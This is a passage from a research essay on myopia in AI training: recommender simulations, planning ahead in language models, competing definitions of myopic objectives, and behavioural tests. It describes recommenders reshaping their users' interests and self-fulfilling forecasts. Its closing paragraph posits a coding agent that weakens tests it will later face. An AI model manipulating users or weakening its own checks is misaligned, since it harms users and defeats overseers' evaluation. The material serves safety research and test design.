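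Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network learned by supervised training to predict which article a user would click, and the site put one of the network's choices at the top of the page. When a user saw an article, users of that type became more interested in its topic. Users who liked the top article also became more likely to return. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users.

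The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using 20 recommenders in each. Population-based training, which selected recommenders on accuracy every ten steps, made them accurate sooner, but it also made the user base and users' interests change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. Selection was associated with more change than ordinary training only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. At lower accuracies, it was associated with less change.

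The simulation shows that selecting on accuracy can increase a recommender's influence on its users, even when influence isn't part of the objective. It can't show how strongly real recommenders influence their users, because the researchers built the influence into the simulation.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, which helps a competitor in the ranking. If there are more learners than steps between selections, the next selection happens before any learner returns to an environment it has influenced.

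In the prisoner's dilemma and the forecasting test, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All Q-learning runs passed with swapping. In the news simulation, swapping had no significant effect on how much users changed under population-based training, and without such training it mainly hampered learning. The copies of the site develop different audiences, so a recommender that suits one may not suit the next.

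### Future losses shape present computation

Pretraining does not reward a language model for influencing later text, but it does train the model's computation at earlier tokens to help predict later ones. A transformer turns each token into internal numbers called hidden states, and it uses the hidden states of earlier tokens when it predicts later ones. The loss on the 50th token therefore depends partly on what the model computed at the 10th, and training adjusts that earlier computation to reduce the loss.

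The objective is therefore myopic about the model's answers but not about its internal computation. Training can lead a model to use some of that computation to prepare for later predictions, even if this makes the current prediction slightly worse.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. They contrast it with breadcrumbs, where the model computes only what helps with the present token, and the results happen to be useful at later positions too. To tell the two apart, they trained models with gradients blocked from later losses to earlier positions. A model trained this way can still read its earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts them for later use. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching matters.

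The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers and normally only has to repeat the current one. At random positions it must instead apply a complicated function to each of the ten previous numbers and add up the results, which is too much for a small two-layer network to compute at once. An ordinary model solved the task by computing the function of each number as it arrived, even when the sum was required at only 1% of positions and about 90% of these results were never used. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a model trained with the gradients blocked and 1.26 for always answering zero.

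On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. The researchers trained models with the design of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Average loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Gradients from later tokens blocked | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

Access to earlier hidden states lowers the loss by 2.05, and the model with blocked gradients keeps 94% of that improvement. Most of what a model of this size passes forward is therefore breadcrumbs. The remaining 0.12 means the ordinary model gives the correct token about 13% more probability on average. The model with blocked gradients was better at the beginning of a passage and worse later on, as one would expect if some pre-caching occurs.

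Wu and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size. But these models had already been through ordinary pretraining, so those with blocked gradients may have had to unlearn preparing for later tokens, which could explain part of the gap. Even the largest model is small by current standards.

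### Rhymes chosen in advance

Choosing a later word and writing towards it is different from preparing useful information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes an example that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Given a first line about a man grabbing a carrot, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Before writing that line, the model had an internal pattern of activity for "rabbit". When the researchers changed the pattern, the model changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

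Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if an internal representation causes both the later word and the earlier words that make room for it. They object to studies that only show that a later word can be predicted from a model's internal state. A model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need a plan, yet its later words would be just as easy to predict.

Their simplest test uses Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After a phrase such as "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the internal patterns for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying them corrected many of the mistakes, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

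The couplets gave weaker results. The largest model found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme sound in the model's internal state at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But when given the new second line without its last word, the model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme than when given the original line. A planned word seemed to shape the words just before it only in a few short phrases, such as "in the night".

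Two studies using other methods also find limited planning that depends on the model and the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that the computation before a token mostly contains information about the next few tokens. On a task that required more planning ahead, models trained only on next-token prediction also encoded information about much later tokens.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the second rhyme word of a couplet from a model's hidden states. The probes worked much better at the line break than at later positions in the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, this gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Also, the last word of the first line already narrows down the possible rhymes.

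The Claude and Qwen-3 models in the main experiments had also received further training after pretraining, which may have contributed to their planning. Hanna and Ameisen note that pretraining puts limited pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" correctly. When a model learns from text it generates, its mistakes remain in the text it has to continue, so reinforcement learning may increase the pressure to plan.

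### Foresight copied from the authors

A model can learn to plan a word in advance without any reward for later tokens, because planning can lower its loss on the present token. People often choose their words with a later one in mind, so a model that predicts the later word can predict the earlier one better. If "accountant" is the next noun 90% of the time, a model that predicts this can give "an" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11 when "an" comes next. A model that uses only the overall frequency of "an" after such phrases, 20%, has a loss of 1.61.

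The same reasoning applies to aims that take much longer. In a collection of chess games, strong players sometimes give up a queen to win several moves later. A model that predicts their moves well gives the sacrifice a high probability in positions where strong players make it. When the model generates moves itself, it will sometimes sacrifice its queen and win. Training never rewarded it for winning, but its moves give up material now for a later advantage, much as the imitator in take-or-invest gives up reward.

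Whether this counts as a failure of myopia depends on which reward we mean. The imitator sacrifices reward in the game, but not the accuracy that training rewarded. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes how an imitator could sacrifice accuracy too. It might give a person an unusually simple plan so that it can more easily imitate that person carrying it out. It would then imitate badly now to imitate well later, which an agent that gives later rewards no weight would never do.

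### What would count as myopic thinking?

Demski has proposed defining myopia by the weight each reward has in each decision. In what he calls absolute myopia, reward n has full weight in decision n, and no other reward has any. He suggests calling an objective myopic more generally if the same reward has different weights in different decisions. A two-step horizon is myopic in this sense, because the third reward has no weight in the first decision but full weight in the second.

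A myopic agent therefore resembles a queue of separate players. In the prisoner's dilemma of Krueger and colleagues, each player gains 0.5 by taking 1 from the player behind. All except the first would be better off if nobody did this, but no player has a reason to stop.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought that absolute myopia wasn't strict enough for safety. A forecaster that values only its present score can still choose a forecast because publishing it will make it come true. Hubinger distinguished goals about the state of the world, goals about the system's own experience and goals about its own output. He wanted systems to have only the last kind, so that they evaluate their output without considering its effects. Such a predictor would try only to give the best prediction. People who read its forecast might still make it come true, but the predictor would not have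 chosen it for that reason.

The two definitions classify several cases differently:

| Behaviour | Violates absolute myopia? | Violates Hubinger's standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating now to raise the next reward | Yes | Yes |
| Simplifying a plan to make later imitation easier | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing a forecast because it will make itself true and score well at once | No | Yes |
| Defecting to get the highest immediate reward from the environment | No | Yes |
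| Investing only because the expert would | No | No |

Demski replied that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output by the value of its expected consequences. The long-run values in take-or-invest are such scores. Hubinger agreed that this would defeat the purpose. He wanted a score that could be calculated without working out the consequences, but had no precise test for this. Whether a system meets this requirement depends on how it arrives at its answers, so one system could meet it and another fail it even if they always give the same answers.

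Demski later said that he had used "myopia" as a label for something he was still trying to define, and that any definition so far, including his own, was probably too hasty.

### Testing for myopic behaviour

A behavioural test can measure whether a system gives up present reward for later reward, though it can't settle how the system thinks. The tester first offers the system a chance to give up some reward now for a larger reward at the next step. The tester then repeats the choice, but this time the later reward arrives whatever the system does.

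If the system chooses the lower immediate reward 40% of the time with the link to the later reward and 38% without it, it is probably just making mistakes. If the figures are 40% and 3%, it is responding to the later reward. Varying the amounts would also show how much the system discounts later rewards. A system that gives up a reward of 1 now only if it gets more than 2 at the next step behaves as if γ were 0.5.

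A negative result is harder to interpret, because a system may be disposed to seek later reward but fail to find a way to get it. Krueger and colleagues kept their environments extremely simple for this reason. They also tested versions in which cooperating didn't reduce the immediate reward, or increased it, to distinguish a preference for later reward from chance and from problems with the learning algorithm. However, their tests mainly show what a learning procedure selects for, because an agent whose policy is a single number can't recognise an opportunity or work out a plan.

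For a language model, the tester must first decide which reward to measure. If the reward is predictive accuracy, the tester needs to find out whether the model writes less accurate continuations now to make its later text easier to predict. The tester could tell the model in some runs that it will continue its own text, and in others somebody else's. If the model's token probabilities changed between the two conditions, that would be evidence of foresight. Repetitive text in both conditions would not be, because a model can repeat itself for other reasons.

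A tester could check whether a coding agent trained with approval at each step prepares for later reward by comparing how often it weakens a test that it will face later with how often it weakens a test that only another agent will face. If it weakens its own test more often, it is preparing for later reward, even if training credited each action only with the approval for that step.
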